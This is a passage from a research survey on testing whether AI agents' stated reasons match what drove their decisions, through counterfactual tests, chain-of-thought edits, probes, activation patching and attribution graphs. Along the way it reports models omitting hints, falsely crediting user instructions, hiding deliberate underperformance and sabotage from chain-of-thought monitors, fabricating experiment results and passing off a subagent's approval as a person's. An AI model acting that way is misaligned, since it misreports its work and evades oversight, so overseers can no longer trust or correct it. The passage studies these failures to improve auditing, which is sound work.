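For its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic planted hints in prompts given to models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models that received the correct answer as a hint often invented a derivation for it and did not acknowledge the hint.

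In both studies, the researchers planted the influence, so they knew what an honest explanation should have mentioned. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such tests cover one known cue and one predefined behaviour. It cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that needed no planted cue. They asked models paired questions and looked for contradictions, such as answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two chains of thought must then have argued for a false conclusion. The method in *Would this change your answer?* also finds chains of thought that give no false reason but omit something important, so a reader could not have predicted the model's action from them.

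These are all failures to mention something that mattered. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by saying "as you asked" when the instruction made no difference to its decision. A test for attribution claims has to count both kinds of failure.

### Comparing mentions with effects

The correlational counterfactual test measures whether a model's explanations mention a changed input more often when the change altered the decision. The investigator changes an input, records whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the changed input, and repeats this over many cases. The test score is the correlation between the two records.

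The investigator could run the purchasing agent on 100 different purchases, each with and without the preference for fast delivery. The invented results below show how often the preference changed the choice and how often the agent's report mentioned the preference.

| | Report mentions the preference | Report doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference changed the choice | 30 | 10 | 40 |
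| Preference didn't change the choice | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With *a* and *b* for the counts in the upper row and *c* and *d* for those in the lower row, the correlation between two yes-or-no records is the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (900 − 300) / √(40 × 60 × 60 × 40) = 600/2400 = 0.25.

Phi would be 1 if the agent mentioned the preference exactly when it changed the choice, and 0 if it mentioned the preference equally often whether or not it did. The agent mentions the preference in 75% of the cases where it changed the choice and 50% of those where it didn't, so its reports are only weak evidence of whether the preference changed the choice.

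The lower left cell holds the reports that attribute the choice to the user's instruction when the instruction made no difference. There are 30, half of all the reports that mention the preference. Some may still be true, since the instruction and the model's own reflex could each have been enough to produce the same choice.

Some older tests count only the cases in the upper row. On that measure the agent gets 75%, and it could get 100% by adding "as you asked" to every report. Another score subtracts from 1 the share of cases where the preference changed the choice but the agent didn't mention it, which gives the agent 0.90. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that this score can reach its ceiling when few decisions change. An agent that never mentioned the preference would also get 0.90 if the preference changed only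 ten choices in 100.

The first version of the correlational test measured how much a change shifted the model's scores for the possible answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) replaced this with a record of whether the answer changed. The simpler version predicts most of the variation in the original, and an outsider can use it without seeing the scores behind the model's decisions. The paper also proves that a model's expected correlation can be above zero only if the model has information about which words matter.

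Phi depends on how often the guidance matters, so a single value can mislead. Suppose the agent still mentions the preference 75% of the time when it matters and 50% when it doesn't, but the preference now changes only one choice in ten. Phi falls to 0.15. More importantly for the office manager, about 86% of the reports that mention the preference would be about orders it didn't change. An investigator should therefore publish the four counts along with the correlation.

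In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank question whether tests of this kind measure faithfulness at all. The tests compare a model's outputs with its other outputs, so they establish self-consistency but don't examine the computation that produced them. In the Rapid Office case, the word "faster" changed the choice and the report mentions the preference, so the case belongs in the upper left cell with the successes. But the model never compared the delivery times, although the report says it did. Only a separate test, such as swapping the two delivery times, would catch this.

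### Training models to mention what mattered

Cheah and colleagues used the test to train two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a neutral word or a biasing hint, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. The model then received its own decision in a fresh context and had to explain it. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

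Before training, phi was near zero. Afterwards it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on inserted words. For biasing hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a different task where the models only answered yes or no on whether an insertion had changed their decision, so one pair may be a copying error.

In the yes-or-no exercise, models learned to recognise which insertions had affected them, but they still failed to mention those insertions in their explanations and often wrote that the inserted word had no effect. Training them to detect an influence did not teach them to disclose it, so the two are evidently separate skills.

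The simplest ways to game the test don't work. Half the training cases involved an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward half the time and have a correlation of zero. The researchers also checked whether the models had begun to copy long stretches of the prompt to be sure of including the right word, and found no significant increase. Explanations did become shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name the wrong thing, but they also give an investigator less to examine.

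A model could also take a subtler shortcut by learning which kinds of words usually change answers and mentioning those, without drawing on anything about its own decision. This would work on insertions similar to those in training and fail on unfamiliar ones, so the best evidence comes from kinds of influence that training left out. After training only on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on biasing hints, a small sign that it had learned something general. Llama trained on hints showed no transfer to inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

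The record of what had influenced the model also came from the model before training. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, so part of the gain could come from decisions shifting toward the old record. The paper is unclear on how far this affects the results, because one passage says that the evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, while the limitations say that it uses decisions collected before training. The detector for mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss a paraphrase, and it would presumably count a sentence that names the word only to deny its effect.

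Training of this kind makes some false "as you asked" reports less likely, because the model loses its reward for a needless mention. But an auditor who later used the same test would partly measure how well the model had learned it. A fairer audit would use different kinds of instructions and decisions, such as standing preferences in real purchases.

### Changing the reasoning itself

If a model uses its chain of thought to decide, changing that reasoning should change the decision. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* lists several tests of this that Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023: comparing answers with and without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or filler, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Paraphrasing shouldn't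 change the answer, since the meaning stays the same.

Edits can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to meaning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that breaking up the format of the reasoning was enough to change some decisions. The raw rate of changed decisions therefore overstated how much the model relied on what the reasoning said. When the study compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, it still found a modest but statistically reliable dependence on the reasoning's content.

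Another problem with free text is that nobody knows exactly which answer should follow from an edited paragraph. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this by using tasks in which a fixed rule connects the reasoning to the decision. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted rubric items true or false, then gives a total. If the researchers flip an item and hand the rubric back, arithmetic gives the new correct total. The other tasks use checklists for fact-checking, queries for verifying claims about tables, and step-by-step traces of short programs.

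The study covered 12 open models. It first measured how often a model's decision fitted the structure it had produced, then how often the decision fitted both that structure and the edited one. The paper puts the average gap at about 18–23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Individual models varied widely:

| Task | Model | Decision fits the model's own structure | Decision fits before and after the edit |
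|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 64% |
| Fact-checking | Qwen3 14B | 86% | 46% |
| Claims about tables | Qwen3 235B | 66% | 56% |
| Program traces | Qwen3 235B | 74% | 16% |

Capable models did worst where they could reach the answer without the structure. A model that is good at programming can work out a program's result from the code and ignore an edited trace. A grade, by contrast, depends on adding up the rubric, and the larger models mostly followed edits to the rubric. This suggests that the purchasing agent's written comparison of suppliers is least trustworthy as an account of its decision when the model could easily choose without it.

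The models were also more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct structure than one that repaired an incorrect structure, so a supervisor who corrects an agent's working can't assume that the decision will change to match. Stronger instructions to trust the edited structure had mixed effects. On Qwen3 8B, the strongest version raised the share of grades that matched the structure both before and after the edit from 52% to 63%, but lowered the same share in fact-checking from 31% to 21%. Training on examples in which the decision followed the edit raised the grading share to 73% but left the fact-checking share almost unchanged at 29%, even though fact-checking accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

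Somov and colleagues had more success when the model passed its structure to a separate tool that calculated the decision. This cut the gap to below three percentage points in most configurations. The paper gives two different starting gaps for Qwen3 8B in fact-checking, 41 and 63 points, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to difficulty with the calculation, though for program traces they conclude that the models had been bypassing the trace.

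The office manager could use the same design. The agent would enter each supplier's price and delivery time in a form, and ordinary software would pick the faster supplier. The form would be the real basis for the choice, whatever the model preferred. The model could still fill in the form wrongly, but the investigator could check the entries against the offers, which is much easier than checking a stated reason.

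These results come from open models running at temperature zero, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models built for extended reasoning. They began each model's chain of thought with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue from there. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They scored only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning.

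To count as faithful, a model had to keep the same position from its reasoning to its final answer, unless it openly explained the change. The planted argument also had to change either the position in the model's later reasoning or its answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Overall scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Models were faithful in 24% of cases in code and 70% in legal decisions.

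Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers had planted an error, and inconsistencies in untouched outputs were comparatively rare, so the result doesn't mean that half of ordinary explanations are false. A typical failure was a silent correction, in which the model accepted the flawed argument in its reasoning and then gave a different answer without explanation. Under the formula, a model also fails if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Some of the failures may therefore be good reasoning.

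On the benchmark, accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness, with a correlation of only 0.09 after the researchers controlled for model and task. Versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B trained only on worked examples had faithfulness scores of 60% and 61%. Reinforcement learning, which currently rewards mainly correct final answers, lowered those scores to 46% and 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards do nothing to keep a model's reasoning consistent with its answer.

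The test is hard to run on commercial models because their providers often prevent outsiders from editing the chain of thought. When the researchers supplied the planted argument in a separate message instead, the models often took it for the user's input. In those cases, the experiment tested how a model responds to a user's bad argument rather than to one planted in its own chain of thought.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied the idea to an agent built on GPT-4o, replacing its first reasoning step with a contradictory one and letting it continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of the audited cases, which Khanzadeh interprets as proof that the reasoning was "Reasoning Theater".

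The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The setup describes 500 questions, but the headline figure comes from only 30 audited traces, 23 of which kept the same answer. The 95% interval for that proportion is about 59% to 88%. The breakdown by subject gives 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, but 30 traces can't be split into three groups that produce those percentages. The paper also reports no comparison with a harmless edit.

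The result may also mean that agents were using their reasoning well by repairing a false premise. In one case, the method made the agent start from a denial that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave its usual answer. Khanzadeh acknowledges that agents often noticed the contradiction in later steps and corrected it. The contrast between science and mathematics is more informative than the headline result because it matches the pattern in *Breaking the Chain* that written steps matter more when the model can't recall the answer.

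Researchers can train models to depend more on their reasoning. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced individual reasoning steps with irrelevant facts and trained three small models on examples where the replacement made the original answer less likely. On questions that combine everyday facts, replacing a step barely affected Mistral-7B before training, but afterwards it made the original answer about half as likely on average.

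The main measure used the same kind of replacement as the training, so it may partly reward a model for being easily derailed by irrelevant statements. Scores also rose on a test that removed steps without replacing them, which is better evidence. The paper says that accuracy did not change significantly, but Mistral-7B fell from 50% to 41% on school mathematics, with error ranges that don't overlap.

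### Reasons that cite their sources

An operator might require the agent to cite evidence for each reason. The purchasing agent would then write that A delivers in two days and cite the relevant line in A's offer. Citations make it easy to check whether a reason is accurate, which is useful because agents sometimes invent facts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built such a check for agents that choose among options, such as financial products, while other parties feed them misleading material. A judge, itself a language model, scores how well each cited item supports the claim attached to it, using only evidence that the user has authorised. The score for an explanation is the average over its claims:

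F = (1/n) Σ_j (support_j / 100),

where *n* is the number of claims and support_j runs from 0 to 100. The judge does this narrow job well. On 60 examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human raters.

The researchers call this measure faithfulness, but it doesn't test what produced the decision. They state that it assesses each claim in isolation, without checking whether the claims together justify the chosen option. A separate score records whether the choice was right. After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.6% on cited support but chose the right option in only 71.3% of cases. Part of the gain in support came from giving fewer reasons, and between 15% and 23% of the trained models' replies contained only one.

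Reasons that fully justify a choice don't show that the model used them to make it. Suppose the purchasing agent takes the first offer in the list, then looks for something to cite and picks A's delivery time. The delivery time is in the offer, supports the claim, and justifies the order under the office manager's preference, so a judge would give the explanation the top score. The investigator can still use the citation to decide which item to change in a counterfactual test.

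### Reading the chain of thought

Despite these problems, chains of thought are worth keeping and reading. A model writes them before it acts, so they can reveal a plan that would be missing from any later report. They are also in plain language, so a person or another model can search them for signs of trouble. The experiments above suggest that they are most informative on tasks a model can't do without written steps, which may include many of an agent's more complicated tasks.

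Some evidence also suggests that reasoning models disclose more than non-reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only one type of hint, a suggestion of what the user believes, and one set of exam questions.

An investigator should give more weight to what a chain of thought contains than to what it leaves out. If the agent wrote, "A is first, I'll take that," before ordering and then reported that it chose A "as you asked", the investigator has strong reason to doubt the report. If the chain of thought contains nothing about the list, A's position may still have decided the choice, just as hints influenced answers without being mentioned in the earlier studies. A comparison of delivery times falls between these two cases,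 because the model wrote it before ordering but might have chosen A without it.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect the behaviour of interest from the chain of thought. A model can give only true reasons and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. When an investigator is trying to attribute a decision, the omitted factor may be the reflex they are looking for.

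A new model can also be harder to monitor than its predecessor, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports in comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

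These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons during an ordinary purchase. The company also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Still, the findings make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence from Astra than it would have been from Sol. OpenAI continues to monitor chains of thought and says it also needs other ways to audit models.

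Training a model's chain of thought directly to look better to a monitor could make matters worse by teaching the model to hide what the monitor penalises. Cheah and colleagues rewarded only explanations written after the decision. Their training therefore put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, though it might still affect the chain of thought indirectly.

A chain of thought can also supply a hypothesis to test. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that uses a new prompt to vary the factors a model calls decisive. If a purchasing agent says it is choosing A only for its speed, an evaluator can swap the delivery times and check whether the choice changes. This works for any reason stated clearly enough to imply a different choice under different facts.

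### Asking a model what it weighs

The evidence so far concerns reasons that models give without being asked. An investigator can also ask the agent directly how much weight it gives to delivery, price or a supplier's rating. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) found that models can answer such questions with some accuracy.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a random weight between −100 and +100 determined how much the character cared about each. The models were given 50 example choices per character, but not the weights. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense, and Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings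 as high ones.

The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to calculate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it to report its weights without making a choice, so it couldn't infer them from its own answers. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which hadn't learned the new preferences, barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01).

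A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. When the models made their own choices for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result matters more for a purchasing agent, because its reflexes come from ordinary training. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

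The experiment doesn't show that the models looked inward because, as Plunkett and colleagues note, the training that instilled a preference could also have instilled a tendency to describe it correctly. One way to investigate is to compare a model's account of itself with the account another model gives of it after similar training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model's access to its own workings gives it an advantage in such a comparison. Either way, a model's report can be useful to an investigator if it predicts what the model does.

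This finding applies only partly to the toner order, because the models reported how they weighed attributes across many similar choices, not what caused any one decision. They also answered questions about five attributes that the researchers had named. If the investigator asks the purchasing agent only about price, delivery and ratings, the answer won't reveal that the agent favours the first item on the list.

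*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) later compared stated and actual influences in individual decisions. It examined 314 cases in which an LLM named one attribute as its main reason but a statistical model of its behaviour identified another. Removing the information about the attribute the statistical model identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the information about the attribute the LLM named changed it in 36.0%.

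The behavioural estimate was therefore the better guide when the two disagreed, although the stated reason often mattered too. The comparison is slightly biased towards the behavioural estimate, because that estimate took account of the choice the model made. It also covers only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often models name the wrong attribute. If the purchasing agent gives delivery time as its reason but its past choices point to list position, the investigator should test list position first.

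## What the model's internal activity can add

Reruns can show whether delivery time or list position tends to change which supplier the purchasing agent orders from, but not what happened inside the model when it placed the original order. An investigator with access to the model's activations can investigate whether the model represents the office manager's preference for speed, when its choice of supplier becomes readable in the activations, and whether the preference feeds into that choice.

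A language model processes text in layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and others called neurons transform what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

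An investigator can often recover the activations behind a past order. If the harness kept the exact text and the provider still has the same weights, running that text through the model again produces nearly the same activations without sampling any new tokens. The investigator can then examine the original decision rather than the new one an ordinary rerun would produce.

### Probes

A linear probe calculates a probability from an activation *h*:

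p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The investigator could collect several hundred purchases, half with a request for speed and half with a request for a low price, and record the activation just before the agent names a supplier. The probe learns from some of these purchases to tell the two requests apart, and the investigator tests it on the rest. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point. This doesn't show that the model used it.

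A probe that predicts the agent's choice is more useful for finding out when the model made that choice. If the probe can predict an order from supplier A before the agent starts to compare suppliers, the written comparison may be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

*Why2Speak* ran this test on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to speak up in a conversation. The paper measures success by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of speaking above a random case of silence, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model began to reason, the probe scored 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's score stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, the probe scored an almost perfect 0.997 before the model wrote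 anything.

This suggests that the reasoning model made its decision late, while it was writing. But the timing result comes from 196 short, synthetic excerpts. In full conversations, some sign of the decision appeared earlier, and a probe trained on the excerpts did little better than chance. The high final score may also come partly from the text itself, since a chain of thought that ends by recommending silence makes the decision easy to read.

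*Why2Speak* also compared the type of intervention the model represented internally with the type it stated. There were five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. It examined 89 cases in which the stated type differed from the true one. Before the model reasoned, the probe's prediction matched the true type in 35% of these cases and the stated type in 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the model reasoned, the prediction matched the true type in 20% and the stated type in 40%.

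By the end, the activations contain traces of the explanation the model has just written, so the probe may only be detecting that explanation. Its result therefore doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one. An investigator who probes the purchasing agent right after it writes "A delivers faster" will face the same problem. The categories are also unreliable, because two people who labelled 120 of the explanations agreed on just 38% of them.

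A probe's score also doesn't show where a preference came from. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. They trained it on the models' default choices, but when they added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, its scores also predicted the resulting changes in choice, with a correlation of about 0.95. A high score for supplier A would show that the model favours A, but the preference could come from the office manager or from training. To find out which, the investigator has to compare scores with and without the manager's sentence.

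The standard objection to probes is that they may detect something that only accompanies the property of interest. A probe for "prefers speed" might respond to urgent wording, for example. Baselines that use only the text help to rule this out, as does training a probe on shuffled labels to see how well it scores by chance. A stronger check is steering, in which researchers add the probe's direction to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Gilg and colleagues did this in Gemma, pushing one task up and the other down. The chance of the model choosing the favoured task went from about 1% at one extreme to about 99% at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

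Steering doesn't always work. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe's predictions of how decisively a model would choose an action had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual values. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the probe measured decisiveness while the edit targeted which action the model chose. The paper also cautions that a failed edit doesn't prove the model ignores the information. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a signal causes a model's behavior just because a probe can read it.

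### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes directly, by copying activations from one run into another:

1. The investigator prepares two prompts that differ only in the office manager's sentence. One asks for the faster supplier, and the other has a neutral sentence of the same length, so that the tokens line up.
2. The investigator runs the guided prompt and saves its activations.
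3. The investigator runs the unguided prompt, but at one layer and one token replaces the activation with the saved one.
4. The model finishes the calculation, and the investigator checks whether the choice has moved toward the guided one.

Suppose A, the faster supplier, is second in the list, so that the reflex favours B. Let *D* be the logit for A minus the logit for B. If these are the only options, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−D). In this invented example, *D* is 2.0 with the guidance and −1.0 without it. The share of the guidance's effect that a patch at layer *l* restores is

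R(l) = (D_patched(l) − D_unguided) / (D_guided − D_unguided).

The investigator patches the final token before the supplier's name, one layer at a time:

| Patched layer (invented figures) | D after the patch | Probability of A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 27% | 0 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 27% | 0 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.0 |

The guidance has started to influence the final token by layer 12. The investigator can read the probabilities from the logits instead of drawing hundreds of samples, as long as the text before the choice stays the same. If the agent reasons first, the text varies from run to run, and the result applies only to the reasoning the investigator used.

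Full recovery at layer 24 does not by itself show where the guidance acts, because the model may already have computed its answer, A, by that layer. In that case the patch only copies the answer. To find where the guidance acts, the investigator needs a comparison in which the answer changes for a reason other than the guidance.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer. In a control version with no opinion, they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so the model changed its letter to keep giving the right answer. Patching the control had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. With the user's opinion, patching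 began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion had reached the final token before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased which answer the model retrieved.

A small group of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced its accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the model answered in free text. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible, so an investigator who has traced one kind of user influence can't assume that another works through the same heads. The study covers only questions on which the opinion changed the answer, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

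Researchers have used the same method to study instructions, which differ from stated opinions. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patched activations between prompts that differed only in the instruction and looked for the layer at which the swap started to change the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched 160 pairs of prompts that favoured short-term or long-term options. Patching had an effect at the words stating the goal in layers 0 to 19, and from about layer 20 the effect was strongest at the final token.

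Critics object that patching can put a model into a state it would never enter on its own. In the toner example, the final token carries a preference for speed although the text contains none, and the later layers may respond to this mismatch in unusual ways. Using real activations from a nearly identical prompt reduces the risk, as do control patches that carry no relevant content. An artefact is also less likely if the patching result agrees with a behavioural test, as when deleting the manager's sentence and patching out its effect both shift the order to B.

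### Instruction and habit inside one model

Researchers have found parts of models that seem to serve trained habits and parts that seem to serve the prompt, but the two aren't fully separate. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) isolated a habit by asking small models for a number between 1 and 30, where every number is a valid answer. Qwen3-4B gave 17 about 79% of the probability it assigned to the valid numbers. When the range was 1 to 40, the model rarely said 17, but switching off a single neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% on new wordings of the request. Switching off any one of 100 random neurons raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

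The investigator can therefore control a reflex without explaining it. Huang and Liu state that their edits do not show where the preference came from or fully explain how it works. The search for a single controlling neuron failed in two larger models. They also found that two edits with similar immediate effects on the answer had different final effects, because later layers processed them differently. The size of an effect at one point in the model is thus a poor measure of its contribution to the decision.

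Conflicts between the prompt and training are easier to study with facts than with preferences. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy. If the model then completes the sentence with "Italy", it is using the prompt, and if it answers "France", it is using its training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites Jin and colleagues, who found that some attention heads mainly carry information from the prompt and others mainly recall learned facts. In the paper's own analysis, models were less likely to follow the prompt when it contradicted a fact about something popular.

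An investigator might look for similar heads in the purchasing agent and switch off those that carry the office manager's preference. The agent's resulting decision wouldn't be pure reflex, however. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same late heads retrieved the answer with and without the user's opinion, so the user's influence and the model's usual processing relied partly on the same heads.

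### Attribution graphs

Investigators using probes and patching usually have to decide in advance what to look for. An attribution graph can reveal influences that nobody thought to test, such as a supplier's position in the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes these graphs as circuit diagrams for the computation behind a specific output.

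The investigator first trains a dictionary that rewrites activations as combinations of features, each of which is active on relatively few inputs. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. For the prompt in question, the investigator estimates how much each active feature *s* contributes to a later feature or logit *t*:

contribution of s to t = a_s × ∂t/∂a_s,

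where a_s is the activity of *s* and the second factor is the rate at which *t* changes with it. After removing the weakest links, the investigator can follow paths from the word "faster" to the logit for A.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is first in the list and leads B by 2.0 logits. In the graph, 0.8 of this lead comes from features for the instruction and the delivery times, and 0.7 from features for list position. The other 0.5 comes from activity that the dictionary can't express. The instruction appears to be the larger influence, but if the unexplained part also comes from list position, position contributed more.

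The gap is a serious limitation when the known paths are close in size. The formula is also only a local approximation, and it normally treats the attention pattern as fixed. The graph may therefore show that information about delivery times reached the output without explaining why the model attended to them. A graph is best used to generate hypotheses. The investigator can suppress the list-position features and check whether A's lead shrinks as the graph predicts. If it does, that would support the path, but the missing part would remain unexplained.

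### Which reasons a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments bear on why a model might leave a real influence out of its explanation. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer *l*, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t].

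The average covers a thousand prompts and every later position t′ in the text. Combining J_l with the model's usual conversion to logits gives a ranked list of words for any activation. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that combines a few of these word directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity, but it strongly influenced what the model could report.

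In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Another test used text with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model gave the correct count. Replacing those numbers changed its answer but not where it broke lines.

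These results suggest that a model can report a basis for its decision only if that basis reaches the J-space. The preference for speed may well reach it, because the agent has to apply that preference to new delivery times. A habit of taking the first offer could run automatically outside the J-space. The agent would then sincerely report the preference and omit the habit, and asking for a more honest explanation wouldn't help. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments didn't involve purchases, and the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

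The line-width test also shows that a model can bring information into the J-space when a question requires it. An agent might therefore correctly answer that A was first in the list, but this doesn't mean it can report that A's position decided the order.

Some choices do depend on the J-space. When a model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice depending on how the last one turned out, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-lens, and swapping one for the other reversed the choice. The J-lens can also reveal a conflict that the model doesn't mention. When researchers began a model's reply with an option it had rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. An investigator could look for a similar signal when the office manager's instruction goes against the agent's reflex, although the researchers wrote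 the model's choice for it, which is different from giving it an instruction.

The J-lens lists words without showing how they relate. If "fast", "first" and "A" all appear before the order, the investigator doesn't know whether "fast" or "first" led to A. Gurnee and colleagues also don't call J-lens monitoring sufficient for safety, partly because a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space.

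### What the model represents but doesn't say

A model that falsely writes "as you asked" may have wrongly registered the user's approval, or it may have registered that there was none. The report looks the same from outside in both cases. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes internal evidence that might separate them. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short description in ordinary words. A Claude-based investigator applied it to transcripts and looked for places where the description differed from what the model had written. People then reviewed the patterns the investigator found.

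In one pattern, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, but internally represented the user as having approved it. This would be a sincere mistake about authorization, unlike a report that the model itself represents as false. In another pattern, the model reasoned at length about a harmful action, although the internal readout suggested it had decided beforehand.

In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 clearly fabricated a result. It rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", though it had no way to run code in that session. At those words, the autoencoder described the model as never having run the simulation and inventing the experiment.

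Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when a model got a subagent to approve the model's action and then treated the approval as a person's. The words "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens as the model wrote the message. This resembles the relay problem, but here the internal evidence suggests that the model represented the approval as false.

Anthropic's examples show what the method can find, but not how often such cases occur. They came mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from the early version of the model. The descriptions may also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn that tools that produce free text from activations can invent details the activations don't support. A phrase such as "never actually ran it" is persuasive because it matches a fact the transcript confirms. A decision about suppliers has no such fact to check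 against, so the investigator would need to support the description with patching or steering.

### Closed models and outside evaluators

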